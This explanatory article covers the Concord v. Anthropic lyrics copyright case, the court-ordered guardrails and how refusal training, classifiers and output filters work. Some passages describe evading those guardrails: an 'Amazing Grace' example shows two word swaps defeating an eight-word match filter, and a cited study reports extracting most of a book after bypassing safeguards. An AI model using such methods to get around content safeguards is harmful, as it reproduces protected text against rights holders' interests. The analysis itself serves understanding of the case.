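# Concord v. Anthropic and output guardrails as a copyright compliance tool

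## The lyrics lawsuit and the court-ordered guardrails

*Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* is a US copyright lawsuit over song lyrics. Eight companies from the Concord, Universal Music and ABKCO groups ("the publishers") filed it on October 18, 2023 against Anthropic, which makes the Claude family of AI models. The publishers own or control rights in musical compositions, which include lyrics as well as melodies. They allege that Anthropic copied their lyrics to train Claude without a license, and that Claude then reproduced the lyrics for users. The complaint listed 500 songs, and the number is now 499.

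Since January 2, 2025, Anthropic has also had to obey a court order about guardrails, the measures it uses to try to stop Claude from giving users copyrighted text. These are trained refusals, instructions to the model, and filters on prompts and answers. Anthropic agreed to the order, which addresses only some of the publishers' complaints.

### What the publishers claim

In the training claim, the publishers say that gathering their lyrics, copying them into datasets and running the model over them infringed copyright, whatever Claude later wrote. In the output claim, they say that lyrics appearing in Claude's answers are new copies. Knowing Machines' *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a research project's guide to the case, divides the alleged copying into the first intake of data, further reproduction during fine-tuning (later training that shapes how a model behaves) and near-identical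 copies in the answers. Guardrails affect only the answers, not the copies that Anthropic made earlier.

In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the publishers say their investigators asked Claude for the lyrics to each of the 499 songs and got verbatim or near-verbatim copies every time. They say dozens of other prompts, some of which never asked for existing lyrics, also produced such copies.

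Both claims allege direct infringement, which means copying, distributing or displaying a protected work, or preparing a derivative work such as a reworked lyric, without permission. Direct infringement requires volitional conduct, meaning that the defendant's own act must cause the copy. This requirement poses little difficulty for the training claim, since Anthropic ran the training, but it is harder to meet for the output claim because a user typed the request. In its April 2026 motion, Anthropic argued that users cause any lyric outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks AI copyright filings. The publishers reply that Anthropic chose the training data and built the system that delivers the copies.

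If the users are the infringers, Anthropic may still be legally responsible for their infringement under secondary liability. This liability can be contributory, which depends on knowledge or intent, or vicarious, which depends on control and profit, and the publishers pleaded both.

The publishers also sued over copyright management information, which is the names, titles and notices that identify a work and its owner. Section 1202 of the US copyright statute restricts removing this information. According to a summary by the law firm BakerHostetler, the publishers say Claude gave out lyrics without it. On September 16, 2026, in *Doe v. GitHub*, the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court whose rulings bind California's federal judges) affirmed the dismissal of similar claims about an AI coding model. Anthropic cited the decision against the publishers the next day, according to PayAuthors'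 *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026).

Anthropic's main defense is fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market, and the defendant carries the burden of proof. The nature of the work and the amount taken seem to favor the publishers, because lyrics are creative writing and the publishers say Anthropic took all or nearly all of each one. So purpose and market effect probably matter most. Anthropic says that training a general-purpose model is a new, "transformative" use of lyrics, and that a court must judge training separately from Claude's outputs. The publishers rely on the Supreme Court's 2023 *Warhol* decision, under which courts consider whether a copier's purpose differs from that of the original. They argue that a product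 that supplies lyrics on request serves the same purpose as the lyrics.

### From Tennessee to the October 2026 hearings

The publishers first sued in the Middle District of Tennessee. On November 16, 2023, they asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a defendant while the case is pending. Anthropic objected that the court had no jurisdiction over it, and on June 24, 2024, the court agreed and transferred the case to the Northern District of California without deciding the injunction request. This chronology comes from Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), which became the guardrail order.

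On August 1, 2024, the publishers renewed their request for an injunction that would require Anthropic to keep its guardrails and stop using unauthorized copies of their lyrics to train future models. Judge Eumi K. Lee, who took over the case that month, heard argument on November 25. She strongly recommended an agreement on the guardrails, according to *Parties agree to stipulation Anthropic maintains “already implemented Guardrails”* (2024), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog about AI copyright litigation. The two sides signed one on December 30, and Lee made it an order on January 2, 2025, more than thirteen months after the publishers first asked for an injunction.

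Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters that in March 2025 Lee refused to restrict training because she found no irreparable harm. She also dismissed the secondary liability and copyright-information claims, then let amended versions go forward in October 2025. Two days later, she refused to let the publishers add piracy allegations because they had failed to investigate them, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Piracy claims can’t be added to music publishers’ copyright case against Anthropic*.

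That refusal led the publishers to file a second lawsuit on January 28, 2026, covering more than 20,000 songs. Lawyers call it Concord II and the 2023 case Concord I. According to PayAuthors' *Music publishers file a second suit against Anthropic* (2026), the new complaint names Anthropic founders Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann alongside the company, and alleges that they used the file-sharing system BitTorrent to download books of lyrics and sheet music from pirate libraries. BMG, another music publisher, sued Anthropic early in 2026. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell followed on August 28, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic’s Claude Is Facing the Music Publishers Now* (2026).

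The number of songs matters because US law lets courts award damages per work. Sony and Warner are seeking up to $150,000 for each pirated song and $25,000 for each removal of copyright information (Hong, 2026, *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft*). At $150,000 a song, the maximum damages would be about $75 million for the 499 works in Concord I and $3 billion for 20,000 works. No court has yet found Anthropic liable over any lyrics.

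In Concord I, both sides have asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on points where the material facts are undisputed. The publishers moved on March 23, 2026, and Anthropic on April 20. At a hearing on October 21, Lee seemed open to the fair use defense and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might qualify, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reports that she also asked the publishers to explain how Claude's lyric writing threatens demand for their songs. She was more critical of Anthropic at a second hearing on October 30. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that she called its fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue. Neither hearing is a reliable guide to how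 she will rule.

As of the latest reports, in early November 2026, Lee had not ruled on the motions. On November 4, the court in Concord II dismissed claims against Anthropic and Amodei but allowed the publishers to amend them, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. The guardrail order remains the only relief the publishers have obtained on Claude's output.

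### What the order requires

The operative terms of the order fill about a page. They define the guardrails by Anthropic's own description, as measures by which it "asserts that it seeks to prevent infringing outputs" of copyrighted content, but they don't list the measures.

Anthropic's basic duty is to maintain, in its current models and products, the guardrails it was already running at the end of 2024. BakerHostetler describes the publishers' motion as a request for "effective" guardrails, but the duty to maintain sets no standard of effectiveness. If a guardrail was letting some lyrics through in December 2024, Anthropic can comply by leaving it unchanged.

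For new language models and new products, Anthropic must apply guardrails "on text input and output" in a manner consistent with the existing ones. Without this clause, the order would have become obsolete within a year or so, as newer models replaced the ones it covered. But a larger model may have memorized more lyrics than its predecessor (that is, retained more of them from training in a form it can reproduce closely), so the same filter could let more text through. Anthropic would then say it had applied the guardrails consistently, while the publishers would say that protection had dropped, and the wording supports either reading. The clause also mentions only text, so it is unclear whether it covers spoken or sung answers.

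The order allows Anthropic to change its guardrails as long as the changes "do not materially diminish the efficacy" of them. Anthropic can therefore replace one technique with another without asking permission. The order does not define "materially" or "efficacy".

While the case is pending, the publishers may also notify Anthropic in writing that its guardrails are not effectively preventing output of their lyrics. A notice can cover any composition the publishers own or control, not just the songs in the suit, and it can concern partial copies and derivative works as well as full reproductions. Anthropic must respond "expeditiously" and investigate, with the publishers cooperating in good faith. It must then send a detailed written response in which it either explains when and how it will address the problem or clearly states that it does not intend to.

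The agreement requires Anthropic to investigate a notice and respond, but Anthropic can decline to act. Some early coverage made this sound stronger than it is. Levy (2024), in *Anthropic Agrees to Enforce Copyright Guardrails on New AI Tools*, wrote that a notice "requires Anthropic's direct intervention", and Gizmodo reported an agreement to "better maintain" the guardrails. The publishers can also report problems that Anthropic has not promised to fix. For example, they could give notice that Claude will weave half a chorus into a parody on request, but if the 2024 guardrails never caught such requests, Anthropic could decline to act without having weakened them.

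The procedure preserves the publishers' right to respond to a refusal by seeking expedited intervention from the court. Anthropic accepts the court's jurisdiction over any dispute about the agreement and its authority to enforce the terms "by all lawful and appropriate means". The order protects the publishers better than a company policy or a private letter would, because Anthropic can't quietly abandon its guardrails and treat the matter as a product decision.

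Neither side admits liability, fault or wrongdoing in the deal. The agreement does not resolve or affect the publishers' request to keep their lyrics out of future training, which the parties "continue to dispute". In a statement to The Hollywood Reporter that Gizmodo quoted, Anthropic said it still looked forward to defending its training under existing copyright law.

### How strong a duty it is

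The order requires Anthropic to keep its guardrails from getting worse more than it requires a particular result. It has no technical specification, so Anthropic doesn't have to use any particular filter or refusal method. It sets no maximum error rate and gives nobody outside Anthropic the job of auditing performance. A hypothetical guardrail might have stopped 99 of every 100 lyric requests in 2024 and stop 97 today. Its success rate would have fallen by two percentage points, while its failure rate would have tripled. The order gives a judge no help in deciding whether efficacy had "materially" diminished.

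The parties have also disagreed about how to measure the real rate. In Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025), they argued over two sets of Claude conversations that Anthropic had handed over: a random sample of 5 million prompts and answers, and about 15,000 more that it had found by searching for titles and lyrics of the songs in the lawsuit. The publishers wanted to show that their investigators still got lyrics after Anthropic had put guardrails in place. Anthropic wanted to know how often those investigators had tried and failed. The court had already found that request fair for the 5 million, and ordered the publishers to disclose how many of the prompts in the sample were their own, how many of those produced lyrics, and how many triggered guardrails or otherwise produced no lyrics. The parties disputed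 whether the publishers also had to provide these counts for the 15,000.

Anthropic reasonably argued that a handful of failures means little without the number of attempts. The publishers reasonably replied that conversations selected by keyword are not a representative sample, so a failure rate computed from them could mislead. A testing protocol in the order would have settled such questions in advance, but without one they were left to litigation. The order's vagueness may also limit enforcement, because US courts generally hold a party in contempt only for violating a specific and definite command. A violation would be easy to prove if Anthropic removed the guardrails entirely, but hard to prove if they slowly became less effective.

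How long the order will last is also uncertain. The notice procedure lasts only "during the pendency of this proceeding", so it would end with Concord I even if Concord II were still pending. The duty to maintain guardrails has no stated end date, but it arose from a request for preliminary relief. Such relief ordinarily lapses at final judgment, and Anthropic could fairly argue that this duty does too. Publishers who want lasting protection would need a permanent injunction or a settlement.

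For other AI companies, the more important point is that the duty rests on Anthropic's consent. The law firm Pillsbury calls the deal a partial injunction, which fairly describes its effect on Anthropic. But Lee made none of the findings about guardrails that a contested preliminary injunction normally requires, including that the plaintiff is likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm. She denied that part of the motion as moot once the parties had agreed. The order is therefore not authority for the claim that copyright law requires filters, and it gives BMG, Sony and Warner no right to send notices of their own.

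The publishers might answer that everybody already accepts the underlying rule. Their summary judgment motion quotes testimony by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models should not output copyrighted content because doing so is against the law. But a prohibition on infringing copies is different from a duty to install a particular safeguard. Even without filters, a company would not be liable for output if its model never reproduced a protected lyric, and it could be liable despite elaborate filters if lyrics got past them.

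No notice under the order or request to enforce it has become public. The lack of public notices proves little, because a notice is a letter between lawyers that neither side has to file. The lack of a motion to enforce is somewhat more informative, because a motion would normally appear on the docket, but it does not mean that the publishers are satisfied. They have attacked the guardrails as ineffective throughout discovery, and in August 2026 they argued that the guardrails show Anthropic's control over Claude's output, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). One plausible explanation for the lack of a motion is that a leaked lyric is more useful to them as evidence than as something to ask Anthropic to fix.

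## How lyric guardrails work and where they fail

The court order leaves the guardrails' technical details to Anthropic, which has disclosed only some of them. Anthropic's chief science officer described the guardrails to the court in *Declaration of Jared Kaplan* (Kaplan, 2024), but most of that section is redacted in the public version. The legible parts show that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests and built filters for the songs in the suit. Many AI companies also use standing instructions and checks on prompts, but little is public about how Anthropic uses them.

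### From training text to refusal

A language model generates lyrics by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, not by looking songs up in a library. Training adjusts the model's numerical parameters to improve these predictions. Kaplan says the aim is to learn general patterns of language, not to store passages for repetition, but concedes that repeated text sometimes leads to memorization. When a passage appears many times in the training text, the best prediction after one line is often the next line, and the model can end up able to reproduce the whole passage.

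Lyrics are especially exposed to this problem. Kaplan says that if the publishers' songs were in the training data, it was probably because their lyrics are all over the internet. Anthropic removes duplicates before training, which helps. But lyric sites often carry slightly different transcriptions of the same song, and software that looks only for exact copies will miss those. Kaplan also says that removing a text after training would require at least retraining the model, so the guardrails have to hold back memorized text that the model can still produce.

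One way to do that is to train the model to refuse. After the main training, Anthropic fine-tunes Claude on a written set of principles that it calls a constitution, including one against copyright infringement. Kaplan says Anthropic does this specifically to prevent Claude from reproducing copyrighted material. The model responds to the whole conversation with either an answer or a refusal. On October 3, 2023, two weeks before the lawsuit, a user apparently linked to the publishers asked for the lyrics to "Chasing After You". Claude replied that it could not give full lyrics "due to copyright restrictions" and offered a short summary.

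A model trained to refuse requests for lyrics tends to turn them down, but it does not compare its answer with the song. The training works best on requests that resemble those in the fine-tuning data, so it may miss indirect ones. A model that has learned to refuse any request for "the lyrics to" a song may also refuse to provide a hymn that has been out of copyright for two centuries.

A company can also place standing instructions ahead of every conversation, usually called a system prompt, telling the model to summarize lyrics instead of reproducing them. Rewriting these instructions takes minutes, far less time than retraining the model. But the model still generates the answer, and it may follow the instructions less reliably in a long or unusual conversation. They also apply only where somebody has inserted them. Besides offering its own app, Anthropic sells businesses access to Claude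 through an interface for software developers, who typically write the instructions for the products they build. Kaplan's unredacted text describes no standing instruction about lyrics, so it is unclear whether one was among Anthropic's guardrails at the end of 2024.

### Checks on the prompt and the answer

A company can also put separate software around the model, such as a classifier, which reads the user's prompt and returns a score or label like "harmful" or "not harmful" without writing any text. Kaplan defines "classifier" in a footnote, but the passage it explains is blacked out. The publishers allege that the guardrails detect prompts seeking their lyrics and notify Anthropic each time, and that Anthropic has studied users' attempts to get around them. Judge Lee recounted these claims in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss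 First Amended Complaint* (2025), where she had to assume they were true. Anthropic says they are "not true".

Even a very good prompt classifier checks only the request. If a user asks for a song about heartbreak and the model reproduces a famous chorus, the classifier would have had no reason to block the prompt.

Catching that case requires checking the answer. A filter compares the model's draft with a collection of protected texts and blocks or cuts the draft if they match. If an app displays an answer word by word, a filter that needs eight matching words can't act until seven of them have appeared, unless the app briefly holds the text back.

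Kaplan says Anthropic had built filters to prevent Claude from reproducing the lyrics of the 500 songs then in the suit. The public text doesn't explain how the filters compare texts. What they catch also depends on the reference collection, which the parties disputed early in the case. In its brief opposing the first injunction request, Anthropic (2024) said it had offered to build guardrails for everything the publishers claimed to own. According to Anthropic, the publishers replied that their catalog was "constantly being updated" and pointed to a public list of song titles, without lyrics. Titles can help a classifier recognize requests for lyrics, but a filter that matches text needs the lyrics.

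In the same brief, Anthropic called its safeguards "generally quite effective" but "not perfect", and said some shorter texts might get past them when a user deliberately misused Claude. That is a significant concession because almost all lyrics are short.

### What an eight-word filter catches

Suppose a filter blocks any answer that shares a run of eight consecutive words with a protected text. Take the opening of "Amazing Grace", which John Newton published in 1779, and imagine that it were still under copyright:

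> Amazing grace how sweet the sound that saved a wretch like me I once was lost but now am found

The passage has 20 words, so a run of eight can start at any of the first 13. An exact copy matches all 13 runs. Changing the eighth word from "saved" to "spared" breaks the eight runs that start at words 1 to 8, and changing the sixteenth from "lost" to "gone" breaks the other five. The longest remaining match is seven words, so the filter finds nothing, although 18 of the 20 words (90%) are identical and in the same order.

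The technical test is much narrower than the legal one. Copyright infringement depends on whether the defendant copied protected expression and whether the result is substantially similar to the original, so swapping two words in a verse would do little to avoid infringement.

The filter is also too broad. The line "I once was lost but now am found" is exactly eight words long. A critic who quoted it to discuss Newton's imagery would probably be making fair use, but the filter would still block the quotation.

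Lowering the threshold to four words would catch the altered verse, which still contains nine matching runs, but it would also block any answer that happened to include "but now am found". A better filter could score overall similarity rather than exact runs, and a second model could classify answers as commentary or copying. Both would reduce these errors, but neither can settle fair use, which depends on more than the words. Length alone doesn't settle it either. In Concord Music Group's summary judgment motion, the publishers cite a Supreme Court case in which copying 300 words, about 0.15% of a manuscript of more than 200,000 words, was not fair use.

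Researchers have found the same limits. Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter that blocked every exact match with the training text, but models still produced training text in slightly altered form. Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, compared standing instructions, filters applied while a model generates text, and "unlearning" (further training meant to erase particular texts). They measured how much copying each method prevented and how much it reduced the model's usefulness, and found that no method did best on every measure.

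A more recent study, *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), tested commercial systems with their safeguards in place and measured how much of a book could be recovered in long, nearly verbatim blocks. For the first Harry Potter novel, the researchers recovered 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 without having to bypass any safeguard. After bypassing safeguards on the other two models, they recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so the figures are not a ranking, and newer models have since replaced all four. Claude's refusals had some effect, since the researchers had to get past them, but after that no later check stopped the model from producing nearly the whole book.

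### The publishers' tests

The publishers divide Claude's lyric outputs into three classes, and guardrails bear on each of them differently.

Direct requests for lyrics are the easiest for a guardrail to catch because the user names what should be blocked. The publishers' claim about all 499 works is also based on direct requests. Their linguistics expert, Robert Leonard, compared the outputs with the original lyrics and found substantially verbatim overlap.

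The publishers say dozens of other prompts also drew lyrics. These were indirect requests and prompts for derivative works, and the publishers describe some of the results as "mashups and mangled copies". A prompt classifier is less useful here, so the guardrail depends more on checking the answer, and an exact-match filter misses mangled copies.

The last class is requests for "new" songs. A filter might catch a copied line in a new lyric by Claude, but if the lyric copies nothing recognizable, the filter has nothing to match, so letting the song through is not a malfunction. The publishers object to those songs mainly because they compete with human songwriting, which is a question of market harm.

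In their argument for the 499-for-499 result, the publishers give neither the models tested nor the dates, so it is hard to tell whether the guardrails failed as completely as the result suggests. According to Anthropic's 2024 brief, the publishers and their agents were getting lyrics out of Claude as early as June 2023, before Claude 2 came out in July. They kept testing after they sued. A result from the summer of 2023 would be good evidence of what Claude could produce then, but it would reveal little about the guardrails Anthropic was running at the end of 2024, which the order preserves.

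Anthropic had strengthened its guardrails by August 2024, when Kaplan told the court that the publishers had not pointed to any infringing output since the additional measures went in and the first injunction papers were filed. According to Concord Music Group and Anthropic's joint discovery statement, by October 2025 the publishers planned to rely on successful tests that apparently came after the change. No failure rate from those tests is public.

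The publishers overreach when they say Anthropic added copyright guardrails only after the suit, a claim reported in PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). The refusal of October 3, 2023, contradicts that, and so does an exhibit from their own expert, in which Claude declined to give the full lyrics to "I Will Survive". Their amended complaint even alleges that Anthropic had adopted "limited guardrails" before the suit. It would be more accurate to say Anthropic had weak guardrails and improved them once it was sued.

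According to PayAuthors' summary of its April 2026 motion, Anthropic replies that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs at issue. Kaplan had already said that accounts linked to the publishers repeatedly asked for the listed songs, in a way that looked nothing like typical use. This is a fair point about how often lyrics reach ordinary users, but a weaker answer to the charge that the guardrails didn't work, because anyone can type a plain request for a song's lyrics. The publishers also say that the set of about 15,000 conversations includes some in which users with no connection to them received lyrics.

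"All 499 works" counts the songs for which at least one prompt succeeded, so it doesn't show how many attempts each song took. By May 2025 the publishers had turned over 4,659 records from their investigation, a little over nine per song, but these were only the records they had chosen to rely on. Anthropic also wanted the records of failed attempts. That month Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen, who handles evidence disputes in the case, refused a broad request for them, partly because lawyers' test prompts can reveal their strategy.

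She later gave Anthropic much of what it wanted. She ordered the publishers to provide the disputed counts for the 15,000 conversations, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic* (2025). In December 2025 she ordered them to hand over every prompt and output from their post-suit testing, including unsuccessful attempts, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025) reports. eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production* (2026) notes that this was the third time the court had considered some version of the question. Anthropic can use those records to calculate how often the post-suit tests succeeded, though testers looking for guardrail failures will find more of them per attempt than ordinary users do.

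### The sample of 5 million conversations

The parties needed records that neither side had picked to learn what ordinary users do, but they disagreed about how many. Anthropic proposed a random sample of 1 million prompts with their outputs, while the publishers wanted 24.5 million, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties in Concord Music v. Anthropic dispute sampling protocol* (2025). An expert for Anthropic called requests for lyrics "exceptionally rare". The publishers answered that a small sample would miss rare but important events, such as an Anthropic founder using Claude to look for their lyrics, according to Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission re sampling protocol* (2025).

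Van Keulen settled on 5 million in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025). She assumed that 0.006% of records would involve lyrics, and set a 95% confidence level and a margin of error of about 11.3%. The margin is relative to the rate being estimated. With z for the confidence level, p for the assumed rate and r for the relative margin, the usual formula is:

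n = z²(1 − p) / (p × r²) = 1.96² × 0.99994 / (0.00006 × 0.113²) ≈ 5 million

At that rate, the whole sample should contain about 300 records involving lyrics, give or take 34. That is enough to estimate how often people ask for lyrics, but rather few for judging the guardrails. Half the sample comes from September 22 to October 18, 2023, and half from October 19, 2023, to March 22, 2024, so each period would have about 150 relevant records. If 15 of the 150 from the later period contained lyrics that should have been blocked, the estimated failure rate would be 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 16%.

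Anthropic wants to use the sample to show that lyric requests are rare and to separate the publishers' prompts from everyone else's. The publishers want evidence from it that the guardrails failed for real users. They could both be right, since a tiny share of a huge volume is still a lot of requests. Kaplan put Claude's traffic in 2024 in the millions of conversations a day. If Claude received only 1 million prompts a day and 0.006% of them were requests for lyrics, there would be 60 such requests a day, or about 22,000 a year. The 2025 discovery filings describe both sides' plans but give no failure rate from the sample.

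The sample also stops more than nine months before the order took effect. Anthropic released Claude 3 on March 4, 2024, so nearly all of the sample period predates that model. In July 2026, a federal judge in California ordered Anthropic to preserve more than 500 million prompts and outputs in the copyright dispute over lyrics, according to Mealey's *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says* (2026). Half date from before January 28, when the publishers filed Concord II, and half from the eight weeks after. Preserving the records doesn't mean handing them over, but they could show how guardrails performed on much more recent versions of Claude.

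## Who is responsible when a user asks for lyrics

Even if the preserved records show that Claude gave users the publishers' lyrics, a court would have to decide whether Anthropic or the user made those copies. On that question, Anthropic cites its guardrails as evidence that it tries to prevent copying, while the publishers argue that they show Anthropic controls what Claude writes.

### What Anthropic says its guardrails achieve

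Anthropic has argued that its guardrails make an injunction unnecessary and has cited them to support its case that users cause any infringing outputs. It has not argued that the guardrails remove liability for lyrics Claude has already produced.

In January 2024, Anthropic argued against an injunction, telling the Tennessee court that it had added safeguards for the songs in the suit and would keep them indefinitely. Anthropic said the safeguards made it "unlikely that any future user could prompt Claude" to reproduce much of those songs. Because an injunction prevents future harm, it said the request was moot if the copying had no reasonable chance of happening again.

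US courts are usually wary of a defendant's argument that it has already stopped, because it can start again once the case ends. The January 2025 order eased that concern by making Anthropic's promise enforceable. It also helped Anthropic defend its training. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's case summary, *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the publishers' evidence of reputational harm came mainly from Claude's outputs, and Judge Lee found in March 2025 that the agreement had already dealt with that harm. The publishers also had no evidence of lost licensing deals, so she refused to restrict training.

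Under US law, infringement is complete once someone makes an unauthorized copy, whether or not they intended to infringe. If Anthropic infringed when Claude gave a user a whole lyric in July 2023, an output filter added that winter could prevent more copies but would not excuse that one. Anthropic's brief allowed for the possibility of infringement, arguing that money could compensate the publishers because they already license lyrics to services such as LyricFind and Musixmatch, and those deals would help a court set a price.

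Guardrails could still reduce the damages. The $150,000 maximum per work applies only to willful infringement. Otherwise statutory damages normally range from $750 to $30,000 per work, so the maximum for the 499 works would fall to about $15 million. Anthropic could cite its guardrails as evidence that it tried not to infringe. The publishers could reply that a company that builds filters for particular songs knows its model can reproduce them. A plaintiff gets one award per work, however many copies the defendant made, so the output claim would add little to the maximum if the publishers also won on training. The output claim matters most if Lee finds that training was fair use.

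Anthropic relied less on the guardrails in its April 2026 motion. PayAuthors reports that Anthropic said it had long used them and later strengthened them, but its main argument about outputs was that the person who prompts Claude is the direct infringer.

### Whose act causes the copy

Anthropic had already made that argument in its 2024 brief, relying on *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings*, a 2008 decision by the federal appeals court in New York. The cable company Cablevision let subscribers record programs on hard drives that it controlled. The court held that the subscribers made the recordings because they chose what to record, even though Cablevision had chosen the channels. Anthropic says Claude's users make copies in the same way.

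Anthropic contrasted Claude with the service in *Spanski v. Telewizja Polska*. In that 2018 case, an appeals court held a Polish broadcaster directly liable for streaming episodes to American viewers who selected them. The broadcaster stored complete episodes, whereas Anthropic said Claude had learned only statistical patterns and couldn't reliably deliver a given text. The publishers' own expert, Ben Zhao, had written that "getting consistent results of this sort from Claude is unlikely" and had called their prompts "attacks". Anthropic argued that people who got past its guardrails by trial and error had caused the copies themselves.

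That argument is good for elaborate prompts but much weaker when someone types a song's title and asks for the words, because that person hasn't worked around anything. The unreliability also seems irrelevant, since a successful attempt still produces a copy even if most attempts fail.

The publishers reply that Anthropic chose the training text and designed the system. They cite *VHT v. Zillow*, a 2019 Ninth Circuit decision about photos on a real estate website. Under that decision, a plaintiff needs evidence that the company exercised control beyond the general operation of its service, selected the material, or instigated the copying.

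The parties disagree about whether Anthropic "selected" the lyrics in that sense. Anthropic says it collected them along with other text from the web, which makes its role look more like Cablevision's choice of channels. The publishers say in Concord Music Group's motion that Anthropic's internal records show it trained on lyrics so that Claude could answer requests for them. If the records show that, the comparison with a video recorder is much less convincing.

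The user's role is smallest when Claude produces lyrics the user didn't request. A Cablevision subscriber got the program they picked, but someone who asks for a new song and gets an existing chorus chose only the topic, and may not know the text is a copy. The publishers say some users received lyrics they hadn't asked for, and those outputs are probably their best evidence on causation. Judge Lee could reasonably treat requested and unrequested lyrics differently.

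The publishers can also argue that guardrails for 500 named songs show that Anthropic controls whether Claude reproduces them. Federal evidence rules generally prevent plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove earlier fault, but allow them as evidence of control if the defendant disputes it. Still, if filtering were enough to make a company a direct infringer, companies would be safer not filtering at all. The ability to prevent a copy seems more relevant to secondary liability than to who made the copy.

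The publishers' investigators typed many of the prompts. Anthropic argued in 2024 that a copyright owner's agents can't infringe the owner's rights, and that showing lyrics to the owner isn't distributing or displaying them to the public. The publishers say that copies served to an investigator count as infringement. *Olan Mills v. Linn Photo* gives them some support. In that case, a federal appeals court held in 1994 that a photo lab infringed by copying portraits for the copyright owner's investigator.

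In that case, though, the lab plainly made the copies. If Anthropic makes the copies in Claude's output, an investigator's prompt can prove infringement much as a test purchase can. But if the user makes them, and that user is working for the publishers, it is hard to see who infringed.

A German court has rejected the argument that users are responsible. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's reproduction of the lyrics of nine German songs. On November 11, 2025, the Munich regional court held OpenAI liable for the outputs. It reasoned that OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed the models and was responsible for their memorization of the lyrics, while users had entered only simple prompts. The court also held that the memorized lyrics were copies inside the model. An output filter can keep users from seeing these copies but doesn't remove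 them from the model.

The judgment was not final when the court issued it, and it doesn't bind American judges. But its reasoning is close to the publishers' own, and its emphasis on simple prompts fits their direct requests for lyrics. That reasoning fits less well when a user works hard to get around safeguards.

### Secondary liability and the incentive to monitor

As a fallback, the publishers claimed that Anthropic was secondarily liable for infringement by others. In August 2024, Anthropic (2024) asked Judge Lee to dismiss those claims, arguing that the complaint did not identify direct infringement by anyone else or allege that Anthropic knew of specific infringing acts.

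Lee agreed on March 26, 2025. As Loeb & Loeb explain, she found it insufficient to allege that unidentified users "might" ask for lyrics. At the hearing, the publishers appeared to acknowledge that they or their investigators had typed at least some of the example prompts. Lee left open whether such prompts could count as infringement by a third party. She accepted that the publishers had adequately alleged a financial benefit, because they said Anthropic was paid for each prompt and each answer, but vicarious liability also requires someone else to have infringed.

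After the publishers amended their complaint, Lee, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, let both secondary claims go ahead on October 6, 2025. Under the test she applied, contributory infringement required knowing of another person's infringement and either materially contributing to it or inducing it. Anthropic challenged only the knowledge element. The publishers offered five arguments for inferring knowledge, and Lee needed only the one based on guardrails. The publishers alleged that Anthropic built its first guardrails after detecting specific infringements, then collected prompts and infringing answers to improve them. Lee found these allegations, together with the alleged alerts about lyric requests, enough to infer that Anthropic knew of specific infringements.

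Complete Music Update's *Anthropic's own guardrails revive full copyright lawsuit from litigious music publishers* reported that Lee ruled that the safety features "prove" Anthropic knew. That overstates the decision, which was based only on allegations that Anthropic could still contest.

Even so, the ruling created an awkward incentive. To improve a guardrail, engineers need records of the prompts that got through it, but if those records help prove knowledge, a company's lawyers may prefer to keep fewer of them.

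Courts can treat willful blindness as knowledge, so a company couldn't protect itself by avoiding evidence of infringement. Under the Ninth Circuit's rule for online services, a company could also be liable if it knew of specific infringing material and failed to take "simple measures" available to it to prevent further damage. A company that fixed the leaks it found therefore had a reasonable defense, while one that recorded leaks and did nothing faced a much greater risk of liability. Vicarious liability similarly covers a company that profits from infringement while "declining to exercise a right to stop or limit it". Guardrails help show that a company can limit infringement, but using them is also a way to limit it.

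The Supreme Court narrowed contributory liability on March 25, 2026, in *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies had sued the internet provider Cox for continuing to serve subscribers it knew were pirating music. The Court ruled unanimously for Cox and held that knowing that customers infringe isn't enough to make a provider liable. The provider must intend customers to use its service to infringe. A plaintiff can show this intent by proving that the provider induced infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

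After *Cox*, monitoring is less risky for AI companies, although the records it produces could still be evidence of willfulness. Guardrails are also more useful as a defense. Anthropic tries to block lyrics, and its terms of service forbid users to seek infringing content, so it would be hard to prove that the company wants users to infringe. The publishers could have argued that Anthropic tailored Claude to infringement by training it to supply lyrics.

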